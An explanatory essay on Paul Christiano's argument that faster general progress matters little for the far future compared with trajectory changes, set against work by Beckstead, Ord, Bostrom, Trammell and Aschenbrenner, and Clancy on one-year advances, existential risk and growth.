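# Speeding up progress versus changing its direction: Paul Christiano's argument

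## What Christiano argued

Paul Christiano is an American researcher who works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Early in his career he also wrote about how to do the most good. In two short essays, he argued that humanity's overall rate of progress matters much less than most people suppose, provided one cares about the very long run. He reasoned that faster progress mostly brings the same future sooner, and that which future arrives matters far more. The essays are *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013), on his blog Rational Altruist, and *On progress and prosperity* (2014), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people use evidence and argument to discuss how to help others most.

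Christiano was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote the first essay. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, lists him as one in its notice *Effective Altruism and Flow-Through Effects* (2013). According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). His argument about progress does not depend on his career in AI. He remarked in 2014 that it was not an argument about AI and that he could have made it just as well in 1500.

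The title of a later essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, could easily lead readers to attribute it to Christiano. The philosopher Toby Ord published it with the research organisation Forethought in 2024. Ord asks a related question, whether faster progress would also bring forward the end of humanity, and said he did not recall reading either of Christiano's posts.

### Speed and direction

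Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In his Rutgers doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) sorted the good that an action can do into three kinds. The first is proximate benefits, such as a child being able to see after her blindness is cured. The second is faster development, since the cured child will probably grow up to produce more, which may make her country's economy grow very slightly faster. The third is a change in the world's trajectory, by which Beckstead meant the rough course over time of everything that matters on a large scale, such as wealth, technology and happiness. He suggested thinking of the trajectory as a set of graphs with time on the horizontal axis.

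A speed-up shifts those graphs to the left, so the same events happen in the same order but earlier. A trajectory change alters their shape, so that civilisation ends up in a different state. Beckstead observed that if Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. He contrasted this with the US Constitution, which was written by a particular group of men, could easily have come out differently, and was hard to amend once in force. Even the Constitution may not affect the world a million years from now, since Beckstead thought it unlikely that the far future would inherit many present institutions intact. Human extinction would be the extreme trajectory change, but he also counted small ones, such as slightly better moral values that each generation passes on to the next.

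A convenient unit for speed-ups is the one-year advance, which comes from Ord's essay. Such an advance puts all of civilisation a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and this lead lasts even if the faster progress that produced it is brief.

Differential progress means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, for instance safety relative to power. Before Christiano's essays, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the idea for technology, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had proposed it for intellectual work. Speeding up a single field is one way to achieve differential progress, and it changes the order of events even though it can look like a mere speed-up. If safety research arrives early and everything else arrives on time, the outcome may change.

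The Forum's entry on *Speeding up development* points out that the word "progress" suggests the developments in question are good. Christiano uses it neutrally, to mean the joint advance of technology, the economy and society along their current path. The dispute is over whether that advance is good for the far future.

### The 2014 essay

Christiano began with an argument he said he had heard from academics, philanthropists, engineers and old school friends. Technological, economic and social progress has gone together with large gains in quality of life and a better ability to cope with trouble. Other things being equal, the pattern will continue, so contributing to progress is very valuable. He cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had written about the general benefits of progress, and said he agreed with many of Karnofsky's points.

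The two had discussed the matter the year before, on a recorded call with Beckstead and two others. In the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), the GiveWell side states the inference more strongly, arguing that settling other planets no longer sounds crazy and that humanity got to that point because a great many people made useful things, few of them with the far future in mind. Christiano's opening remarks were more tentative than his later essay. He said that people understand very little about the long-run effects of poverty relief, economic development or faster technology, and that the question deserved more effort than it was getting.

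By 2014 Christiano had an answer, though he was still hesitant because so few people shared it. He first conceded that the usual inference holds for the people of the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500, and called it a dominant consideration for them. He believed that society underestimates the welfare gains from growth, and he found it unpleasant to be on the anti-progress side of so many arguments.

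Christiano's argument assumes that the welfare of a future person counts nearly as much as the welfare of someone alive now. Since far more people may live later than live today, their combined interests outweigh ours, and a benefit that fades out after five centuries is small by comparison. A reader who rejects this assumption can still rank progress near the top. Christiano was addressing people who accept it, add up welfare across everyone who will ever live, and judge a gamble by its average result, but still put general progress first. He thought they were making a factual error.

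Christiano thought that people who expect faster progress to improve the distant future misread the historical record. He accepted that when two things have gone together in the past, that is some evidence that they will go together again. But once there is a clear explanation for the past link, predictions should rest on the explanation. If it gives no reason to expect the link in a new setting, the old correlation adds no evidence (he used the statistician's phrase, that the explanation "screens off" the correlation). He thought it was clear why progress and better lives have gone together. Better technology improves lives at the time and leads to still better technology a little later. Those two effects explain the whole record, so no unexplained correlation remains to suggest a further benefit in the distant future.

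Similarly, an early growth spurt makes a boy tall for his age at twelve and taller still at thirteen, but it doesn't necessarily make him a taller adult.

This step shows only that the good record of the last few centuries is no reason to think progress affects the far future, which leaves open whether it does. It also assumes that the two links fully explain the historical association. If growth has also made people kinder or their institutions steadier, part of the association comes from those changes, which might last. Christiano granted that there was some evidence for the effect on kindness but set it aside as speculative.

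The link between technology now and technology later must end at some point, because growth cannot continue forever. Christiano relied here on a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Limits to growth* (2009), Hanson considered a world economy that doubles about every fifteen years. Over ten thousand years it would double about 670 times, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so if an economy of ten billion people grew by that factor, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes the passage and adds that three thousand years would be enough to require one such person per atom.

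Christiano misstates Hanson's calculation, which used a different period, rate and unit. In Christiano's version, if growth continued at one percent of its current rate for one percent of the Sun's remaining life, each atom would be worth 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as all of modern society. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because growth on the terms he stated is even less able to continue than he claimed. One percent of the Sun's remaining five billion years is fifty million years, and even at a hundredth of today's rate, that allows more than thirty thousand doublings, a factor of roughly 10 to the power of 10,000.

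One objection is that this argument counts atoms when it should count value. A 2009 post on Econlib, an economics site, made this objection to Hanson, arguing that once virtual reality works well, growth could continue for ever inside simulations and everyone could preside over a private utopia. Hanson doubted that simulated experiences, however enjoyable, could be better than ordinary life by so many orders of magnitude. Computing also has physical limits. Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that computing power, if it kept doubling every two years, would reach its theoretical ceiling within about 250 years, and another by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that no civilisation could keep up that pace for more than 600. After that, the simulations could not become larger or more detailed, so the experiences inside them would have to keep improving at a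 constant percentage rate without any more computation. The limit on atoms does not strictly rule this out, but it is hard to see what would drive the improvement.

Christiano expected progress to reach a plateau, a later period in which quality of life hardly rises any more. Reaching it a century early would add a century of plateau, which is worth something, but people living deep in that period would be no better off. A head start would last for ever if progress stopped in 2100 at whatever level it had reached. Christiano thought this implausible, because the ways in which progress might stop depend on what people do and what they have invented, and hardly at all on the date.

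Christiano argued that faster progress does little to improve civilisation's chance of surviving long enough to reach the plateau. It makes societies richer and better able to cope with danger, but it also brings the problems forward "at almost the same rate". Almost every problem that could permanently change human affairs is, he wrote, "of our own making", and asteroids and the burning out of the stars are slow by comparison. He thought that people in 2014 barely had the ability to ruin their own future, apart from climate change and a particularly bad nuclear war, and that nearly all of that risk would come from new technology.

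The "almost" leaves a little room for natural hazards, whose timing doesn't depend on human progress. The rest is a judgement about where the danger comes from, which the essay asserts more than it defends. This judgement matters because if most of the danger came from outside, a more advanced civilisation would be safer, and even someone who cared only about the far future would have a strong reason to favour general progress.

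Christiano combined these points in a thought experiment in which someone magically replaces the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The calendar years of the nineteenth century would be a lot more fun, he wrote, but "in the long run all of the same things happen", a hundred years sooner. In this scenario, people in 1800 would get railways and anaesthetics at once, and penicillin would arrive in 1828. The First World War would break out in 1814, and the first atomic bombs would fall in 1845, on a world exactly as ready for them as the real world was in 1945. Someone born in 1810 would have a very different life, but it is hard to name anything that would change for someone born in the year 100,000.

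That person's situation could depend on how quickly people create problems, or acquire the ability to create them, relative to how quickly they learn to solve them. A general speed-up raises both rates. Christiano still guessed that progress has a positive but modest long-term effect, far smaller than its effect over the next few generations. He rated differential intellectual progress as about ten times as important as intellectual progress in general.

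Christiano noted that nothing since 1500 seems to count against his view. But that history doesn't favour his view over the usual one either, because, as he also noted, the two only start to predict different things once technology has stopped making lives better.

### Along the path and across it

The 2013 version of the argument has a different emphasis. Christiano had been approaching the subject since January of that year, when *Pressing ethical questions* (2013) urged more thought about where society is going and less hurry to get there. The goal he had in mind was, roughly, a stable, technologically sophisticated civilisation that could act on careful argument and reflection. In *How useful is "Progress"?* he compared today's world with tomorrow's and asked how much better tomorrow's is.

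The comparison puzzled people when Christiano brought his posts to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where many readers were already sympathetic to this kind of view. One reader pointed out that nobody gets to choose between today and tomorrow. Christiano replied that nobody chooses between an A-minus and a B-plus on a test either, yet it makes sense to ask how much better the higher grade is. He wanted to know how much it would be worth to have the change from today's world to tomorrow's happen right now. The answer affects decisions such as whether to spend a career speeding up science.

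He then split every action into a part parallel to progress, which moves the world further along its existing path, and a part at right angles to it, which moves the world off that path. A cheaper engine, for example, brings forward a world of cheap travel that was coming anyway, and it may also shift the balance of power slightly towards large states. Christiano held that the sideways part will typically have a much larger effect for someone who adds up welfare across all times and does not mind when it occurs.

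The sideways part of an action typically matters more, but not always. Each part's contribution depends on how far the action pushes in that direction and how much a push in that direction matters. Suppose a step across the path matters a thousand times as much as a step along it. If an action takes a hundred steps along for every step across, the sideways part still contributes ten times as much value. At ten thousand steps along, the ratio reverses. Splitting an action into these parts also doesn't show whether its effects are good or bad. The engine's effect on the balance of power might be large but impossible to call good or bad in advance, and an effect that is as likely to be good as bad adds nothing on average.

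Another LessWrong reader raised the more basic objection that the argument seemed to assume its own conclusion, that net progress comes to about zero. Christiano agreed that it somehow felt like begging the question but denied that it was. He said his assumptions were all about the intrinsic value of the next year's events, which is separate from progress. He rewrote the post to make this clearer.

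A little arithmetic shows how the defence can work. Let V₀ be the expected value of everything that happens from now on, V₁ the expected value of everything that happens from a year from now on, and e the value of the coming year's events in themselves, that is, the good and bad in the lives of the people who live through it. Then

V₀ = e + V₁.

If the future is long, e is a tiny fraction of the total, and V₀ and V₁ are nearly equal. Exchanging this year's world for next year's therefore gains or loses very little. The calculation does not assume that technology is good, bad or neutral, so the charge of circularity fails. It does assume that next year's world would have the same prospects if it arrived a year early, which restates the 2014 premise about man-made dangers. It also assumes that the reader does not value benefits more for coming sooner.

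If a year of change has roughly no net effect on the future, its good and bad parts must roughly cancel. Christiano (2013) lists these parts in *Taxonomy of change*, including the slow running down of the universe, disasters, the using up of natural resources, social and political change, new infrastructure, and economic and technological progress. He added philosophical progress after a reader noticed that it was missing. Some of these changes are plainly bad for the future, so the others, taken together, must be good by about the same amount.

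Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary year carries a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that wipes out the whole future, and uses up resources whose loss reduces the future's value by another one part in ten thousand. For the gains and losses to balance, everything else that changes during the year must improve the prospects of a surviving world by about 0.11 percent. This is a more favorable view of the passing of time than one might expect from an author on the anti-progress side, and it becomes more favorable the more dangerous one thinks the present is. The argument doesn't identify which changes produce the improvement. It could come from new technology, better institutions, or another year's thought about what to aim for, and part of it may come simply from having got through a dangerous period.

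## How much a one-year advance is worth

Christiano's arithmetic dealt with the start of the future, the year that an advance skips. Ord also considered the end of humanity's future, and found that the value of an advance depends on what causes that end.

### Two kinds of ending

Let q(t) be the value of year t, counted from today, and let T be the year in which humanity ends. If the values of different years can be added up, the whole future is worth the area under the curve of q from 0 to T. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* builds a general framework on this model. The framework allows many views about what makes a year valuable, including happiness, knowledge and art. It excludes views on which a year has no value of its own, such as the view that only the average welfare of everyone who will ever live matters. Ord also gives late years the same weight as early ones.

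If the first year of the future is A and the rest is B, the default future is worth A + B. After a one-year advance, civilisation skips A and lives through B a year early.

Suppose first that the end is fixed by the calendar, as it would be if humanity lasted until the Sun burned out. Civilisation then finishes B with a year to spare and spends that year, C, at the level it has reached by then. The advance has swapped a year at today's level for an extra year at the final one:

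gain = C − A ≈ q(T) − q(0).

Now suppose that progress itself brings the end, for instance through an invention that leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. The advance brings the invention forward along with everything else, so there is no spare year. The future is worth B alone, and the change is

B − (A + B) = −A ≈ −q(0).

In the essay on Forethought's site, Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

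The approximations treat value as roughly constant within a year. Ord calculates that if value changes by less than 5 percent a year, the estimates of A and C are accurate to within 5 percent. Neither estimate depends on what happens in the middle, because both futures contain the same golden ages and dark ages.

The loss in the second case depends on the current year being good. One reader of the essay thought that the suffering of animals on factory farms currently outweighs the value of human lives, and that progress will eventually end it. For that reader, skipping the current year would be a gain. Ord accepted that this could be right, but pointed out that it is very different from the usual case for progress.

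Ord argues that the usual case for progress has a gap, not that progress is bad. The record of rising living standards would look the same whether or not progress was also bringing humanity's end nearer. He lists plausible endings that progress would not hasten, such as the death of the Sun, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and others that it might, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources and slow institutional decay. He does not say which kind is more likely. Economic models tend to hide the gap by assuming an endless future, so that progress can be brought forward by any amount without using that future up. Ord's essay for Forethought likens this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each year borrows from the next year's benefits and the debt never falls due.

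An unknown sign can still leave a favourable bet. If p is the probability that the end is fixed, the average result of a one-year advance is

p × [q(T) − q(0)] − (1 − p) × q(0) = p × q(T) − q(0),

which is positive whenever p is greater than q(0)/q(T). Ord gives the example of final years ten times as good as present ones, where a 10 percent chance of a fixed end is enough, and he thinks this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. The catch is that q(T) has to be the final level in the futures where the end is fixed. An asteroid that struck next century might arrive long before life had become ten times better. Most of the 10 percent therefore has to come from late endings such as the death of the Sun, which humanity would reach only by first surviving every danger of its own making.

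### The advance as a share of the whole

Suppose, for illustration, that this year is worth 1, each year on the plateau is worth 100, and the future lasts a million years, about the lifespan of a typical species. If the climb to the plateau takes only a few centuries, it hardly affects the total, which is about 100 million.

| Change | Effect on total value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One-year advance, fixed end | +99 | about 1 in 1 million |
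| One-year advance, progress-driven end | −1 | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance of losing the whole future falls by one percentage point | +1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

On these figures, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about as much as 10,000 one-year advances. This comparison slightly overstates the value of an advance, because the gain of 99 assumes that humanity survives. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, the expected gain is about 79.

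A better plateau doesn't change the ratio. If a plateau year is worth P, the advance gains P − 1 and the total is about P × T, so the advance's share is

(P − 1) / (P × T) ≈ 1/T

for any P much larger than 1. Raise the plateau from 100 to a million and the advance gains 999,999, but the total rises to a trillion and the share is still about one in a million. Only the length of the future matters, and a longer future makes the share smaller.

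This result depends on the plateau. If value grew by 2 percent a year until a fixed end, being a year ahead would make every later year 2 percent better. The total would then rise by 2 percent however long the future lasted, which would be worth more than the percentage point of survival in the table. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially over such timescales. He suggests that the value of a civilisation spreading through space might instead grow with the cube of time, as the volume it occupies would. The final year would then be worth four times the average year, and the share would be 4/T, which is still tiny.

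When a reader of Ord's essay linked to Christiano's two posts, Ord replied that the plateau argument differs from his own. He thinks it shows that survival and some other trajectory changes matter even more than progress, but not that progress is as likely to be harmful as helpful. Showing that would require asking how the future ends. He added that the gain from an advance can still be vast in absolute terms, for example if it means one more year of a civilisation that has spread to billions of billions of worlds. This is compatible with Christiano's claim that people living deep in the plateau would be no better off, since the gain comes from an extra year of such lives.

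The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill did the same calculation in an early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They divided history into periods and assumed that an advance adds one more period in the final state. The benefit is then the length of a period multiplied by the difference in value per unit of time between the last period and the first. It is modest if value levels off modestly above today's level, and enormous if value rises enormously. This is Ord's fixed-end result, and assuming an extra period rules out his other case.

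Ord sorts other changes by whether their value grows with the length of the future. The value of an advance doesn't grow this way, even though the lead itself lasts for ever. Making every future year better by a fixed amount is worth more the longer the future lasts. The value of making every year 1 percent better depends on both the length of the future and its quality. The same is true of lowering the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value. A lasting 1 percent improvement has to be one that nobody would have made later anyway, and that condition is hard to meet. Preventing extinction easily meets it because extinction is irreversible.

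Ord uses "speed-up" only for a permanent increase in the pace of progress, so that a society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. He calls a one-off head start an "advancement". In the example, if the plateau is a thousand years away, a 1 percent speed-up reaches it about ten years sooner. This gains less than 1,000 units if the end date is fixed. If progress determines when the end comes, it loses nearly a million, because civilisation passes through every stage faster, including the plateau. Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups are really advancements. For example, farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it early probably only brought its effects forward.

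This assumes that a lead lasts. One critic of Ord's essay thought it very implausible that anything done today could predictably change the world more than a few centuries from now. Ord answered that the date alone doesn't determine the quality of life in the year 3000, so a civilisation that was a year ahead in everything would stay ahead. He expected lasting effects mainly from work at the frontier of knowledge, technology or institutions, and less from helping poorer places catch up. If a lead fades, the gain is the difference between the level of life when it fades and the level today. In the example, a lead that disappeared once life was three times as good would gain 2 units instead of 99, and the kind of ending would no longer matter.

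The share of 1/T does not account for cost. Ord guesses that advancing everything by a year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year, which would cost roughly $100 trillion at current world output. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in the later version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next century at about 1 in 22,000. They cite a conservative estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth. This would raise the chance of survival by a little under one in two million, which is almost half the value of a one-year advance in the million-year example, for a four-hundredth of the money.

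Safety spending doesn't always beat the advance so clearly. Greaves and MacAskill also consider spending up to $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across. On their assumptions, this would raise humanity's chance of survival by only about one in 300 billion. Per dollar, that is worth roughly a quarter as much as the advance if the future lasts a million years, and a few hundred times as much if it lasts a billion. These figures rest on rough guesses about risk and cost, but they show that the advantage of spending on survival depends on finding a risk that is large enough and cheap enough to reduce.

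### The cost of delay in stars

The strongest case for a very large gain from speed comes from astronomy. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out later has less to use. Human progress doesn't change how fast this happens, so it resembles Ord's fixed end.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars and that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, that would be enough to run about 10³⁸ simulated human lives every century, so each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives. For readers who doubt that a simulated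 mind could be a person, he also made an estimate that assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though, on these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can influence last years or decades. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. This is the same ratio as in the table, for a longer future. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about as much as an advance of T/100 years, which is 10,000 years when T is a million and ten million years when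 T is a billion.

The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Bostrom argues that such a person should put much more weight on speed if there is some chance that people alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space. Slower technology would mean that more of them die of old age first, and such a person would have to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

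In *Astronomical waste*, a blog post that shares Bostrom's title, Christiano (2013) estimated that the accessible universe loses at most about one part in ten billion of its value each year. The universe has existed for more than ten billion years, so without specific evidence we shouldn't expect its usable resources to be running down much faster than that. The estimate relies on the age of the universe, not a count of galaxies, and it would fail if some process had recently begun to destroy resources much more quickly. The known processes, stars burning and space expanding, seem slow enough to be consistent with it.

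Readers of the 2014 essay raised the astronomical objection with Christiano. One pointed out that a civilisation starting a year earlier could reach a light year further in every direction. Christiano agreed that the question was empirical, but replied that the extra fraction of resources is very small, so most of anyone's long-term impact comes from changing the probability that humanity has a long future. He thought the benefit of those extra resources was at least a few orders of magnitude smaller than other considerations in favour of faster progress.

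Bostrom's count and Christiano's fraction are compatible, because a ten-billionth of an astronomical total is still an enormous number of lives. The fraction is the relevant figure for comparing a one-year advance with protecting the total. On Christiano's estimate, a project that let us settle space a year earlier would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of existential catastrophe by more than one in ten billion.

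## When the speed of progress changes where it leads

Christiano's conclusion holds only if the speed and direction of progress are nearly independent. If faster progress changes humanity's chance of survival, then speeding it up also changes humanity's trajectory. The value of a speed-up could then be far larger than the plateau argument implies, or strongly negative.

### Dangers that keep to the calendar

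The clearest exception is a danger whose timing doesn't depend on human progress. A reader commenting on the 2014 essay gave asteroids, supervolcanoes and perhaps visitors from other planets as examples, and argued that humanity's odds of surviving them depend on how advanced it is when they arrive. Christiano put the combined risk of all such dangers at less than 0.01 percent a year. The reader considered even that a large risk. If progress continues for another thousand years, a yearly risk of 0.01 percent adds up to about a 10 percent chance that a make-or-break event arrives while humanity is still developing.

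Christiano replied that the thousand years make no difference to the value of speed. Suppose humanity becomes safe from natural disasters after T more years of progress. A one-year advance makes it safe after T − 1 years, so humanity avoids one year's risk, or 0.01 percent, whether T is fifty or five thousand. Only someone who could skip the whole period would gain the full 10 percent. He added that working directly on the hazards would do more. Cutting the coming year's natural risk by 1 percent does about as much good as making all progress 1 percent faster for that year, and the world spends so little on natural risks that the cut should be much cheaper. The reader largely accepted the arithmetic.

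The figure of 0.01 percent is too high, at least for extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reasoned from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At 0.01 percent a year, our species would have had about two chances in a billion of surviving this long. They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a figure below 1 in 870,000. At 1 in 87,000, the reader's 10 percent falls to about 1 percent, and at 1 in 870,000 to about 0.1 percent.

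A long record of survival could mislead, because nobody would be around to study a short one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias and found that it could seriously distort the result only if early humans had almost no chance of developing science quickly. A more serious limit is that the record covers only extinction. An eruption that hunters living in scattered bands could survive might still permanently ruin an industrial civilisation. The record also leaves out natural events that modern conditions make worse, such as an asteroid strike that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack.

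Natural extinction risk therefore gives a one-year advance a very small lasting value. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the risk is about the same size as the one-in-a-million gain from an extra year on the plateau.

### Risk per year and risk per step

Some man-made dangers also build up with time. Each year that rival states keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of war. Other dangers come once, at a particular stage of development, such as when people first try a technology whose effects nobody knows. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the first kind state risks (risk per year) and the second kind step risks (risk per step). The economist Li Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI companies in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which increases the total danger from existing systems but doesn't change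 the danger from each advance.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year for a hundred years, and also has to take one step that carries a 10 percent risk. The yearly risk adds up to 9.5 percent, so the chance of surviving both is about 81 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts fifty years and its risk falls to 4.9 percent, while the risk from the step stays the same. The chance of surviving both rises to about 86 percent.

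A one-year advance in this example removes a risk of 0.1 percent, which is worth about a thousand times as much as the extra year on a million-year plateau. This is a gap in the 2014 essay. Its premise that progress hastens problems and solutions almost equally fits well when each step of progress carries a risk. When each year carries a risk, progress can bring forward the end of the problem as well as its beginning, and the problem of nuclear weapons has already begun. However, progress has to be what ends the danger. Faster technology won't shorten the nuclear standoff if it lasts until a political settlement that technology does nothing to hasten.

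Hurrying can also make the step itself more dangerous. In the example, doubling the speed does harm overall once it pushes the risk of the step above about 14 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give two reasons to expect some effect of this kind. People learn about a technology partly by using it more and partly by waiting, because some side effects appear only with time. Waiting also allows time to develop laws and technical safeguards. Scaling up is irreversible in their model, so a society that goes slowly can still stop when bad news arrives.

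A perfectly even speed-up would make the research and the law-making faster too, so those delays would shrink along with everything else. But a side effect that takes twenty years to appear would still take twenty years. The more we need to learn from slow effects like this, the more a general speed-up raises the risk per step.

### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turned the case for speed into an economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the first version, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth during a "time of perils", a limited period in which humanity can destroy itself, raises the risk at first but improves the chance of survival in the long run.

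The 2024 version starts with no safety policy at all. The level of technology, A, fixes the danger per year, δ(A). Adding up that danger over all future time gives the total

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). The speed of progress, dA/dt, appears only in the denominator: the faster technology passes through a given level, the less time humanity spends exposed to the danger at that level. Jumping ahead to a more dangerous level frightens the people alive at the time, but it still lowers the total, because humanity would have had to pass through that level anyway. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed cannot make matters worse.

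For X to be finite, the danger has to fall towards zero eventually. That seems a lot to hope for if technology has raised it so far, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If x is the share of potential output that people consume, the danger is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1.

The danger rises with technology and falls with restraint. Because β exceeds α, a society that held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety would become safer. A poor society values extra consumption too highly to do this, so its risk climbs. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, and past some point the planner gives up enough consumption for the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and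 then falls as countries get richer. Long-term survival is possible in this version only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than it would if welfare rose with the logarithm of consumption. They cite macroeconomic estimates that it does fall this fast.

In their worked example, today's risk is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 0.07 points for each year skipped. The gain per year is one year's risk multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else. Christiano gave the same rule for asteroids, but here it applies to a man-made risk.

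The result holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while separate safeguards improve on a fixed timetable. The safeguards keep the total danger finite if technology grows slowly enough, but if technology speeds up and the safeguards don't, the total becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. The result also relies on a planner, which is another generous assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a bad enough failure of policy, if it lasted, could make slowing down safer.

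They also examine dangers that come from developing new technology. Whether speed raises the total danger depends on how sharply the danger per year rises with speed. Let the danger per year be proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year for half as many years, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, the danger per year is four times as great for half as long, so the total doubles. If ζ is below 1, the total falls, so speed still helps. Good policy widens the range in which speed helps, but mainly when one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases is such a precaution, but safety equipment is not, because each laboratory has to buy its own.

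In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. In a passage from that version, quoted by the business blog 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), they add that there can be an upper limit, because faster growth may make existing technology less dangerous but new experiments more dangerous.

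Their model does not fit well with Christiano's plateau, because it lets technology improve without end. If technology levels off, the danger per year stops falling too. A million-year future then requires the yearly danger on the plateau to be no more than about one in a million. Reaching the plateau sooner would still reduce the time spent in worse conditions, but whether it is that safe depends on what people build on the way.

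### A year without science

Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered viruses. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) compares the world as it is with one that stops doing science for a year. The pause leaves later generations somewhat poorer and less healthy, but it also delays by a year the moment when small groups can engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones.

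Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 percent in every later year and adds about 0.19 years to life expectancy. In a simplified version with a child and a grandchild, only the grandchild benefits, and the combined gain is about 0.39 percent of lifetime welfare. Both face the added yearly risk of dying, so the break-even risk is half of 0.39 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year. Science is worth continuing if it adds less risk than that. Clancy's preferred, more detailed model lowers the break-even point to 0.12 percent.

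Clancy estimated the size of the danger using a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records at short-term prediction, debated long-run risks with subject experts. Up to 89 superforecasters but only 14 experts gave biosecurity forecasts, and he calculated the yearly risks from their answers.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
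| Yearly risk of human extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Both figures for the risk of death are well below the break-even point. The experts' figure is equivalent to an extra pandemic as deadly as covid was in 2021 every two and a half years, and even then the benefits of science outweigh the harm.

The risk of extinction changes the answer. On the experts' figures, slower science is better in one version of the model if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is over a hundred times lower, so, scaling proportionally, the future would have to be worth more than ten thousand years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But readers who accept Christiano's values think the future is worth far more than ten thousand years of present welfare. The million-year plateau in the earlier example is worth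 about 100 million, which would make the pause better even on the superforecasters' figures.

The effect of faster progress on total risk depends largely on whether it also brings forward the end of the dangerous period. In Clancy's baseline, science brings forward the start of the period, but some upheaval that the pause doesn't affect ends it, so faster science adds a year of exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with humanity already in danger and assume that technology ends the danger, so faster progress removes a year. Christiano assumed that progress brings the start and the end forward equally, which leaves the length of the dangerous period unchanged.

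Each possibility has some support. Both groups of forecasters expected the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to decline after 2050, and if science causes that decline, there is a case for reaching it sooner. But Clancy also describes a future in which the defences come from AI, which advances largely outside academic science. Speeding up academic biology would then give attackers their tools earlier without bringing the defences any sooner.

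### Being rich and growing fast

Progress might also improve the future by making societies work better. In response, Christiano separated the effects of being rich from the effects of growing fast. A rich country can afford good hospitals and disease surveillance. But if societies always have about the same wealth when they reach a given stage of technology, reaching it sooner doesn't equip them any better for its problems. Faster progress would then change the outcome only if the pace of growth itself affected how well societies work.

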